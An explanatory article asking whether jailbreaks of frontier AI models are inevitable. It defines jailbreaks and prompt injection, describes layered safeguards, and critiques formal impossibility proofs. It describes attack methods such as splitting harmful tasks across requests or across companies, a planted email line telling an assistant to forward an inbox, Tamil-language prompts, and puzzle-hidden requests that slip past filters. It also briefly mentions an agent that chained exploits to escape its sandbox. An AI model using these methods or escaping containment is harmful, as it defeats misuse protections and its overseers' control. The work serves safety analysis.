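# Whether jailbreaks of frontier AI models are inevitable, and how developers should disclose the risk

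## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the documents that describe them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and produces behavior they were built to block. The word comes from the iPhone community, where it meant removing the manufacturer's limits on a phone. In AI it mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and especially frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Because these models can write software, explain laboratory procedures and search code for security flaws, their developers try to stop them from helping anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Users have looked for ways around those measures since the early months of ChatGPT.

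Some developers now say openly that they cannot prevent every jailbreak. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it expected people to find some in its own. Whether that is true and how a company should describe the remaining risk both depend a good deal on what counts as a jailbreak.

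### What the word covers

Published definitions of "jailbreak" broadly agree. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that attacks models to test them, applies the term to any technique that gets past the technical measures around a model. Kumari's *Explained* (2026) gives a similar definition from Microsoft's threat researchers: a technique that causes a system's safeguards to fail, with consequences that depend on what the safeguards were meant to prevent. Anthropic treats "bypass" as a synonym for "jailbreak". A safeguard is any measure against misuse, whether inside the model or around it.

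Prompt injection is a different attack from jailbreaking, though the programmer Simon Willison (2024), who did much to popularize the term, complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. Willison attributes prompt injection to the way developers build applications on language models, joining trusted instructions and untrusted input into one run of text. Suppose an assistant reads a user's email, and one message contains a hidden line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model may treat that line as an instruction. Safety training doesn't forbid forwarding email, so the attack can succeed without any safeguard against misuse failing. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. Under Willison's test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection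 only if trusted and untrusted text have been joined. The two attacks can still occur together, since a planted message may contain a jailbreak.

Testers measure jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the startup Gray Swan found that prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an open Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. Readers can infer little from those figures about how either model would respond to a user who asks for help with a weapon.

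Retraining a downloadable model is different from jailbreaking it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has them can keep training the model until it no longer refuses. This technique, called fine-tuning, changes the model itself and requires no clever prompt. The person doing it runs the altered model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and account controls don't apply. The claim that jailbreaks are inevitable therefore concerns models that people use through a service the developer controls, or the refusals of a downloaded model that no one has altered. For open-weight models, removing the safeguards through fine-tuning is a separate and usually easier route to the same harm.

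### Four cases at the edge

An innocent-looking request to fix the flaws in a program's source code may be ordinary work or a jailbreak, depending on which flaws the model finds. In a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists the repair of simple or already identified vulnerabilities among the uses its filters should allow. But a model has to find an unknown flaw before it can repair it, and many attacks also begin with finding flaws. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss.

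The phrase "built to block" raises another difficulty, because developers set some filters to stop requests they believe are probably harmless, as a precaution. A prompt that gets one of these requests through has bypassed the filter without obtaining anything the filter exists to prevent. Anthropic counts this as a minor jailbreak, and it put the Amazon finding that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June 2026 in that class. Counting it as a jailbreak seems right, because the safeguard failed to do what its developer had set it to do. But this means readers can learn almost nothing about the danger from a report of "a jailbreak" that gives no further detail.

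Because the developer draws the boundary, it is also well placed to dispute claims that someone has crossed it. When a researcher claimed within days of Fable 5's launch to have broken its controls, Anthropic replied that the technique did not bypass its safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Outsiders can judge such a dispute only if the developer has said beforehand what the classifiers should stop.

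Extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, is an easier case. Many people call this a jailbreak. Anthropic places it out of scope because it publishes its system prompts and does not try to prevent their disclosure, so there is no safeguard to bypass. A business that has built a product on someone else's model and told it to keep the instructions secret may reasonably disagree, but its complaint is about confidentiality, and the person who extracts the prompt gains no dangerous capability from it.

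A user can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. Kumari lists breaking a request into smaller steps among the ways people try to get around a refusal. The developer may be happy to allow each answer on its own, so no filter has made an error on any single request. The result is still a jailbreak, because the user has obtained by prompting what the safeguards exist to prevent. The problem is harder when the user spreads the parts across several companies' models, because no single developer's safeguards have failed by their own standard and no single developer is in a position to notice.

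In the last case, an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) breaks into a third party's computer system although nobody asked it to. This is not a jailbreak, because nobody prompted the model to get past its safeguards. It would be a jailbreak if a user had coaxed the agent into the break-in, and a prompt injection if a planted web page had done so. FAR.AI mentions a developer that disclosed how an experimental model chained exploits to escape its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 reports results on jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards, on prompt injection and on the model's own reckless actions in separate chapters. Press accounts are less careful. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* opens its report on a rating scheme for jailbreaks with recent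 headlines about models "letting loose from their safeguards". That is a different failure with different remedies, and a company's warning about jailbreaks does not cover it.

### The layers a request meets

Access rules limit who can use a model before anyone sends it a prompt. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5, with extra safeguards, was released for general use. Someone without access to Mythos 5 has to defeat Fable 5's safeguards to reach the same capabilities.

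The next obstacle is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. This training is part of the model, so it applies wherever the model runs. It has gaps because, as Kumari explains, no training covers every way of framing a request. The model's output also varies from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that fails once may work when the user repeats or alters it.

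A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads the requests sent to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks those it judges harmful. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, the system hands it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user so. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the fallback model as unable to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its built-in training, and 4.4% of the time once the first generation of these classifiers was in place. Kumari reports that the test used 10,000 prompts, which would mean about 440 successes with the classifiers in place. She also reports that OpenAI is developing classifiers that watch a model's internal signals while it writes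 and can interrupt it partway.

Monitoring happens after the model responds, so it cannot take back an answer the user has already read, but it is the layer that might catch a task split across many requests. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists attacks spread over many requests as one reason.

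An account ban ends the attacker's access, which prevents them from refining a technique. It does little to stop an attacker if they can open a new account quickly and anonymously, so its effectiveness depends on the rules for opening an account.

Anthropic combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them, an approach it calls defense in depth. In the launch post, the company says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. This goal is more modest than prevention and relies heavily on monitoring after the model has answered. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, likewise describes safeguards for both the model and the system around it, along with their known limits, in its *FMF Technical Report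 on Mitigations* (2025).

### Why dual use has no clean boundary

All of these layers need a line between what to allow and what to block. The line is easy to draw at the extremes. In Anthropic's example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but should not help synthesize the most tightly banned chemical weapons. Many requests in between are dual use, meaning that the same help serves both legitimate users and attackers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four bands.

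| Band | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission); writing exploits; finding flaws that other models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find; scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
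| Benign use | Debugging; secure coding; fixing known flaws | Allow |

The middle rows are the difficult ones. A security consultant with a signed contract and a thief may type the same sentence. As Anthropic says, they differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier's only evidence is the text, including whatever the user claims, and a thief can claim to be a consultant. Better classifiers will misinterpret fewer requests, but they cannot determine a fact that the request does not contain. Verifying authorization requires access rules and some check on identity.

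The line also moves, because Anthropic defines the riskiest kind of flaw-finding by comparison with other widely available models. A request can drop to a lower band when a competitor releases a better model, even if neither the request nor Fable 5 has changed. Biology raises the same difficulty, because skill at designing the viral shells that deliver gene therapies could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic at first sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the classifier block far fewer harmless requests.

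Developers manage the uncertainty with a safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. This produces false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both false positives and correct blocks. Anthropic's use of the term "false positive" also varies somewhat. The system card for the later Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block", which could exclude harmless requests that it blocks deliberately. Readers comparing rates between models need to know which definition each rate uses.

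A low rate of harmful answers also means little without the rate of needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure and be useless. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a third-party benchmark, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart and scores models on both.

### How far a jailbreak reaches, and what it gives

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviors, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behavior, so an attacker need not start over for each request. Definitions of "universal" vary. FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical or cyber threats. Anthropic refers to "an entire class of harmful behaviors" in its redeployment post but gives no percentage. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's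 How to Fix It* requires that the technique work consistently across a wide variety of harmful queries. A prompt that worked on 70% of cyber requests would not meet FAR.AI's definition but might well meet the other two, so a report that no universal jailbreak was found depends on the definition used as well as on the model.

Findings about a model's jailbreaks depend partly on how hard testers looked for them. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the safeguards with the developer's permission. The testers may be company staff, hired specialists, government institutes or members of the public who submit findings to a bounty program. Independent testers such as FAR.AI run similar attacks for public comparison.

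How much a successful jailbreak matters depends largely on its capability gain, or uplift, which is what it gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model tricked into flooding a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy that service, so the jailbreak adds almost nothing. When Anthropic rates capability gain in its draft severity scale, it also considers whether the output speeds up experts or only helps novices, and it gives a lower score to a technique if an expert is needed to separate the good results from the bad.

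### Where developers report the risk

Statements about jailbreaks appear in several kinds of public documents, written for different readers. A launch post announces a model to customers and the press, and mixes claims about safety with claims about performance and price. Anthropic wrote in its launch post for Fable 5 that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks".

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is more than 300 pages long and was corrected twice in its first month. It calls breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

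A safety framework is a developer's standing policy across models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), it usually identifies key risks, sets capability thresholds that call for more scrutiny or protection, describes tests of whether a model has reached them, and specifies the safeguards required if it has.

A prospectus is the document a company gives investors when it offers them securities such as shares. Securities law requires it to describe the material risks to the investment, known as risk factors, so it presents a jailbreak as something that could lose the company money or customers, or harm its legal standing.

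## What "inevitable" can mean, and what the mathematical proofs show

Anthropic said of Fable 5 that full robustness is probably impossible and that it expected people to find jailbreaks. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first could be true and the second false, because a safeguard could have a flaw that nobody ever finds. The word "inevitable" can mean either claim, or at least two others.

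### Four claims

Someone who calls jailbreaks inevitable might mean any of the following.

1. Existence: some prompt gets past the safeguard.
2. Discovery: someone will find such a prompt at a cost they can afford.
3. Universality: someone will find a universal jailbreak.
4. Harm: someone will use a jailbreak to do serious damage.

The existence of a working jailbreak prompt does not mean that an attacker will find it. A message encrypted with a 128-bit cipher has a key, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody considers the cipher broken just because a key exists. Judging whether an attacker will find a working prompt also requires knowing how common such prompts are, how much the attacker learns from a failed attempt, and how many attempts the attacker gets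 before the developer steps in. Jailbreakers may well be better placed than codebreakers, because many different prompts might work and a partial answer can show that an attempt came close, whereas a wrong key usually reveals nothing. Researchers have to test models to find out whether these advantages exist in practice.

A universal jailbreak also requires that techniques transfer from one request to another. If a filter's mistakes are unrelated, so that each harmful request needs a different technique to get through, attackers could keep finding narrow jailbreaks indefinitely without finding a universal one. But if the mistakes share a cause, such as a writing style that the filter always misreads, a single technique may work for every request.

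Whether a jailbreak causes harm depends mostly on conditions outside the model. The answer has to be correct and make the attacker meaningfully more capable. The attacker also needs the skill and materials to act on it, and has to succeed before anyone stops them. A narrow jailbreak could be enough if it exposes an unknown flaw in widely used software. A universal jailbreak mainly helps with long projects, in which the attacker has many follow-up questions.

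The mathematical results are almost entirely about whether jailbreaks exist. Two of them also cover how much effort an attack takes, but only for models that meet special conditions.

### Vassilev's proof, premise by premise

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. According to the announcement, there will always be some way to make an AI system disregard its rules. The trade press accepted this without question. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* added that the only requirement is finding the prompt, which makes finding it sound easy.

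The preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) set out the argument in December 2025, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it the following May (Vassilev, 2026). The preprint's argument has four premises.

1. Every decision an AI system makes is a computation. A guardrail therefore amounts to a program that checks statements, and this checker accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify.
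2. An ideal system accepts prompts of any length.
3. The set of prompts that a policy forbids and blocks is infinite. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer prompt that the policy still forbids.
4. For any such checker, there is a true statement that it will never accept, whatever proof anyone offers.

The fourth premise is Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem in a form that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. To prove it for guardrails, Vassilev takes a large number n and considers, for each blocked prompt x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

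A program can search through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then print that x. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes few bits to write (20 for a million), so for large n the program is far shorter than n bits. If it printed an x, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement the checker had just verified would be false. The program therefore never stops, which means the checker cannot verify the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

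The mathematics up to this point is respectable, but Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system output undesirable information does not follow from it, for three reasons that a reader can check against the preprint's definitions.

The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs. A guardrail has to determine whether a prompt asks for something forbidden, which doesn't require working out how long a program must be to print that prompt. Before stating the theorem, Vassilev gives an example of the kind of truth at issue, that a certain prompt is unacceptable under the policy. A proof that no checker could verify some truth of that kind would at least bear on guardrails, but Vassilev's proof uses the statement about program length instead.

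A second problem is that Vassilev picks x from the set of prompts that are unacceptable under the policy and blocked. By definition, then, the guardrail has stopped x, even though nobody can prove how complex x is.

Finally, the program in the proof goes through the blocked prompts in order of length, so as written it must be able to tell which prompts are blocked. But a program that can do this for every prompt is already a perfect filter for that policy, and the argument was supposed to rule out perfect filters. The mathematics would still work if the program searched all strings instead, but it would no longer depend on the policy.

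Real models accept prompts of limited length, and Vassilev offers a separate theorem for them, with a proof that splits into two cases. In one case, short programs output every blocked prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker does not verify the statement, but a checker should not verify a false statement. Also, when the number of prompts is finite, a long enough table could list the right decision for each. Vassilev correctly observes that Earth does not have enough resources to test every string that fits into a modern model's input. This is a good reason to expect that developers will miss things, but this practical limit does not depend on Gödel's work.

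None of this shows that robust guardrails exist. Vassilev's conclusion may well be true of every useful chatbot now on the market, but the proof doesn't establish it.

### Whether Gödel's theorem carries over to classifiers

A better link between incompleteness and guardrails might repair the argument, depending on what kind of thing a guardrail is. Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. If such a system is consistent and can express enough arithmetic, there are statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

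A safety classifier, by contrast, reads a text, computes a score and compares it with a threshold. It returns an answer for every prompt, and sometimes the answer is wrong. Its mistakes have ordinary causes, such as training examples that did not include a certain phrasing, or facts missing from the text, as when the consultant and the thief type the same sentence. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev also gives a reason of this kind, that human language is so rich that there are effectively limitless ways to hide harmful intent. This is a better argument than the theorem, but it is about language and how well classifiers learn it, so better classifiers could weaken it.

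Even for a checker that relies on proofs, incompleteness need not help the attacker, because the checker can block whatever it fails to clear. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, makes this precise for a related problem, in which an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper decides which may run. One requirement is that a program never perform a certain forbidden action. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can catch every violation by watching the program run, but that no set of rules backed by checkable evidence can clear every safe program.

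The paper's example is a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth century. A gatekeeper who requires proof of safety will therefore have to reject the program. That may block a safe program, but it doesn't help an attacker.

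So the limit is on usefulness. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can still guarantee a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. A time limit on each program makes every case decidable, although a checker that is always correct must then run for nearly the whole limit on some programs. Hard cases were rare in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, and they are typically built on purpose. Pérez-Acle also says that the results do not imply that deployed agents will fail.

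*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a related argument, combining Gödel's theorem with two other results from logic to show that nobody can certify a fixed AI system as safe once and for all. But a system that nobody can certify may still have no jailbreak. A developer may also be certain that a jailbreak exists without knowing where to find it.

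### Proofs about what a model retains

An older family of results starts from how language models learn. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text, good and bad, and then train it to behave well. If the later training suppresses bad behavior without removing it, perhaps the right prompt can always bring it back.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this thought into a theorem in April 2023. They score every sentence on some behavior, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then write the model's output distribution P as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well behaved part:

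P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. Alignment training makes α small. A prompt changes the weights, because a model adapts to the text in front of it. Each sentence that fits the bad part better than the good part shifts the balance toward the bad part. The number β measures how far a typical sentence of that kind shifts it, on a logarithmic scale. If the bad part has an average score of γ, then a prompt of

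(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the whole model's average score to within ε of γ.

The prompt an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad behavior becomes rarer. For models of the Llama family and two fairly mild behaviors, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30, which means a starting weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of one to seven sentences. Making the bad behavior a million times rarer would add at most three sentences. In an experiment on a Llama 2 chat model, behavior deteriorated after about as many sentences as the theory predicted.

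In extensions of the theorem, a fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, lengthens the required prompt in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's refusals make later good behavior more likely, so the user needs more text overall. Generating several answers and keeping the best one helps only a little, since the extra prompt length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that alignment training lowers α, making bad behavior rarer, but raises β, making it easier to distinguish from good behavior. They estimated a β five times smaller for a model without such training, though they treat this as a preliminary indication.

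The theorem assumes that α is greater than zero, that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, and that it remains distinguishable from the good part as the text grows longer. Vassilev objects that the theorem relies on strong assumptions about adversarial prompts that may not hold in practice, and Wolf and colleagues also call for more realistic assumptions. In their experiments, they used stand-ins for the two parts because nobody knows how to extract such parts from a real model.

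This proof shows how to construct the prompt as well as that one exists, so it is relevant to how difficult an attack would be. The construction draws on a source of text that already displays the unwanted behavior, and Wolf and colleagues trained a model to supply that text for their experiments. Such a source is easy to obtain if the behavior is disagreeableness, but someone seeking closely guarded laboratory knowledge may not have one. The theorem also does not cover a separate classifier that reads the prompt or the answer and can block it.

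*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, August 2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Wolf and colleagues scored single sentences, whereas Su and colleagues looked at whole answers, which they call explanations. They divide each prompt into a concept, such as how to make a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. People usually attack models this way, since someone who wants to know about explosives gains little from an answer about something else.

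Each explanation counts as either harmful or safe. A model is jailbroken on a harmful concept if the total probability of harmful explanations reaches some threshold p. An attacker then needs about 1/p attempts to get one, or a hundred if p is 1%. The main theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The model gives meaningful answers to harmful prompts, does not fall back on the same reply to every request, and has not lost the harmful explanations it picked up in training.
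- The attacker is bounded. By rewording the query, they can shift the model's distribution over answers toward the harmful region by at most a distance ε.

Under these assumptions, the probability that a jailbreak is within the attacker's reach is at least

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(a_ε))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a_ε grows with the attacker's reach ε and with the number of harmful explanations. The factor γₛ (unrelated to Wolf and colleagues' γ) measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the part of the safe region that the attacker cannot reach.

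Su and colleagues title the theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but its guarantee depends heavily on γₛ. As a hypothetical example, let Φ(a_ε) be 0.999. If γₛ is 1, a jailbreak is within reach with a probability of at least 99.9%. If γₛ is 500, the guaranteed minimum drops to 50%, and at 1,000 it drops to zero. The theorem therefore does not rule out a model that training has moved far into safe territory. Su and colleagues doubt that developers can achieve this, because there are many more possible harmful answers than human-written safe ones to train on. That is a reasonable guess about training data, but it is not part of the theorem.

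The probability in the theorem is taken over the different models that training might have produced, so it is not the success rate of an attacker's attempts on one model. The "bounded adversary" assumption limits how far the attacker can move the model to ε, but it also presupposes that the attacker can find queries that move it that far.

Su and colleagues also note that their framework does not fully cover long conversations and takes a fixed view of what counts as harmful. They propose a partial remedy for jailbreaks that changes how alignment training treats harmful prompts. On a standard set of attacks, it lowered the average success rate from 42% to about 37%, but it also slightly lowered the model's helpfulness score.

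### Proofs about filters

Both theorems leave open whether a filter outside the model could catch jailbreaks that the model itself fails to stop. *Jailbreak Paradox* (Rao, Choudhury and Aditya, June 2024), which is marked as work in progress, argues that no filter could do so in general.

Its first result is that there will always be language models for which nobody can build an arbitrarily accurate jailbreak classifier. The proof starts with the most powerful model that can be jailbroken, where power includes both accuracy and alignment, and assumes that this model has a perfect classifier. A developer could then attach the classifier to the model, so that it replies with something harmless whenever it detects a jailbreak. The combined system would be at least as accurate and better aligned, making it more powerful than the most powerful model, which is a contradiction.

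The proof by Rao and colleagues does not reach a contradiction if "the most powerful model" means the most powerful one that can be jailbroken. With a perfect classifier, the combined system cannot be jailbroken, so it is outside that group and can be more powerful than any model in it. Perhaps they mean instead that the most powerful model of all can be jailbroken. In that case the contradiction is real, but the proof has assumed that even the best possible system has jailbreaks. There is also no guarantee that a most powerful model exists, just as there is no largest number.

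The second result in Rao and colleagues is more plausible. They say one model dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something, and they claim that a dominated model can never detect all jailbreaks of the dominant model. They give the example of a model that cannot read Tamil and so will not recognize a jailbreak written in it. In a small trial, three models judged nine responses to jailbreak prompts in Tamil. GPT-4o, the strongest, judged seven correctly, Tamil-Llama two, and Llama 2, which knows hardly any Tamil, none. GPT-4o judged only one of its own three responses correctly.

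The general proof is weaker than the example. One model may be worse than another at writing sonnets but just as good at spotting requests for nerve agents, so a gap in ability matters only if it makes the model worse at detecting jailbreaks. A filter that cannot process Tamil can also block all prompts in Tamil. Tamil speakers would rightly object, but the loss would again be one of usefulness.

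Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, put the idea of an outmatched filter on a much firmer footing in July 2025. Their main theorem has the following ingredients:

- a source of innocent prompts with plenty of variety,
- a filter that runs significantly faster than the model it protects,
- a requirement that the filter let innocent prompts through with high probability,
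- a standard assumption from cryptography, that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. In the classic design, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time dividing by a fixed large number and keeping the remainder. Nobody knows how to speed this up by using more machines. The person who made the puzzle knows the prime factors of the fixed number and can use them to take a shortcut, so making a puzzle is much faster than solving it.

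Ball and colleagues show that for any such source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of generating malicious prompts that together defeat every filter of this kind. Each malicious prompt hides a harmful request inside a puzzle, and the filter cannot tell these prompts from innocent ones. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but the filter does not have enough time to detect that there is a puzzle. Generating the malicious prompts takes about as much computation as generating innocent ones, so this result, too, shows more than that such prompts exist.

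The words "there is a model" limit what the theorem proves. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys the instructions inside, and they concede that its behavior may be contrived. The theorem shows that no recipe for fast outside filters works for every possible model, but it does not show that any particular chatbot has this weakness. A developer who trained its own model also has some control over whether it decodes secret messages and follows them, whereas in the paper's setting the model is untrusted from the start.

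Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to turn up in real systems. They cite a flaw in Ethereum blockchain programs that people considered a theoretical curiosity until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. The precedent is a good reason to take the construction seriously, but it is only weak evidence that attackers will find its equivalent in a given product.

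Further theorems in the paper extend the result. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key of its own, even much stronger filters fail. If harmfulness is itself hard to recognize, filters that check the model's answers can also fail, including some that use more computing power than the model. A last theorem covers filters that rewrite suspicious prompts. All of these filters sit outside the model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to involve the model's internal workings. The theorems don't apply to OpenAI's planned classifiers, which look inside the model, and don't show whether those classifiers work.

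### Three systems to try the proofs on

One way to test a claim of inevitability is to look for a system that would make it false. Three candidates are a system that refuses every request, a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge, and a model that only vetted people can use. The table shows how each proof applies to the first two.

| Proof | Assumption about usefulness | System that refuses everything | Model that never learned the knowledge |
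|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | None | Not covered, since the bad behavior has no weight | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Su and colleagues | The model gives meaningful and varied answers | Excluded by assumption | Not covered, since harmful answers must survive training |
| Rao and colleagues, on perfect classifiers | Accuracy counts toward power, with no minimum | No conflict, since the claim concerns only some models | No conflict, for the same reason |
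| Ball and colleagues | The filter passes most innocent prompts | Excluded by assumption | Not covered, since the model must have harmful outputs to give |
| Vassilev | None | Contradicts the conclusion | Excluded by the preprint's own statement of scope |

A system that refuses everything is useless, but it has no jailbreaks. Any sound proof that jailbreaks must exist therefore has to use the fact that the system does something for its users. Ball and colleagues and Su and colleagues are explicit about this. Vassilev's argument never mentions usefulness, so it can also be applied to a system that blocks every prompt. It still yields a true statement about program length that the checker cannot verify, and from this it would follow that some prompt gets through. Since no prompt does, the conclusion does not follow from the theorem.

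Removing dangerous material before training is the more interesting case, because the resulting model could still be useful for nearly everything. An attacker might get past such a model's refusal and receive a confident but worthless answer. That isn't a jailbreak by the definition used here, because the attacker doesn't get the dangerous help that the safeguards exist to withhold. Vassilev limits the result to systems that contain undesirable information, so it doesn't apply to a model without any.

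Removing even some of the harmful training data weakens one of the proofs. Before turning to jailbreaks, Su and colleagues show that a well-trained model will imitate whatever harmful material its training data contained. Their bound on the model's error for harmful prompts is the bound for all prompts divided by the harmful share of the data. If the overall error is at most 0.05 and a tenth of the data is harmful, the error on the harmful part is at most 0.5, so the model must have learned a fair amount of it. If only a hundredth is harmful, the bound is 5. Since the error can never exceed 1, that bound doesn't guarantee that the model learned any of the harmful material, though it still might have.

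It is less clear how far removal could work in practice. A capable model might reconstruct a missing procedure from general chemistry. A user could paste in the missing document, or an agent could look it up. In some dual-use fields, the dangerous knowledge can't be separated from the useful knowledge. For example, a model that could not find flaws in software would be a poor programmer. Removal is most promising where the dangerous knowledge is specialized and hard to find, as in parts of biology. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every model must have jailbreaks for every kind of harm, but they may still be unavoidable in a general-purpose coding model.

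Restricting access to vetted users doesn't affect any of the proofs, because none of them depends on who is using the model. If a prompt that defeats the safeguard exists, it still exists after access is restricted, but it is less likely to be found. Suppose that one attempt in ten million succeeds. A public service that receives a hundred million hostile attempts can expect about ten successes, so at least one is nearly certain. If a handful of partners make ten thousand such attempts between them, the chance of even one success is about one in a thousand. These odds hold only while the users are the people the developer meant to let in. A stolen password or a dishonest employee gives an outsider the same opportunity, and how likely that is depends on the vetting and the security of the accounts.

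## The record of attempts to break deployed safeguards

The mathematical proofs don't show whether anyone will find a jailbreak with the resources they have, or whether anyone will find a universal one. People who expect both mostly argue from experience. They reason that testers have broken every safeguard they attacked hard enough, so testers will break the next one too.

The claim that any safeguard will break if people try hard enough can be impossible to refute, because whenever a safeguard survives, its critics can answer that nobody has tried hard enough yet. To make the claim testable, they would have to specify the effort beforehand, for instance by predicting that a skilled team will need no more than a month. So it matters who broke each safeguard, how long they took and what help they had.

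### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The jailbroken models' answers to forbidden requests were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

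UK AISI also compared two unnamed models released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas developers defend most heavily. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a technique that was already public. Breaking the second model's took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

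Protection also varied widely within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies described a model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Between companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Attack time depends on who is attacking and what they already know, and Davies called it a "pretty rough metric".

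There is little sign so far that models become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming smarter, as some researchers had hoped. In data from a public attack competition, UK AISI found that a model's score on a standard science test explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes improvements in robustness mostly to the effort companies put into building and testing defenses. This explanation slightly weakens the inductive argument for inevitability, because the early defeats may partly reflect how little companies had invested at the time.

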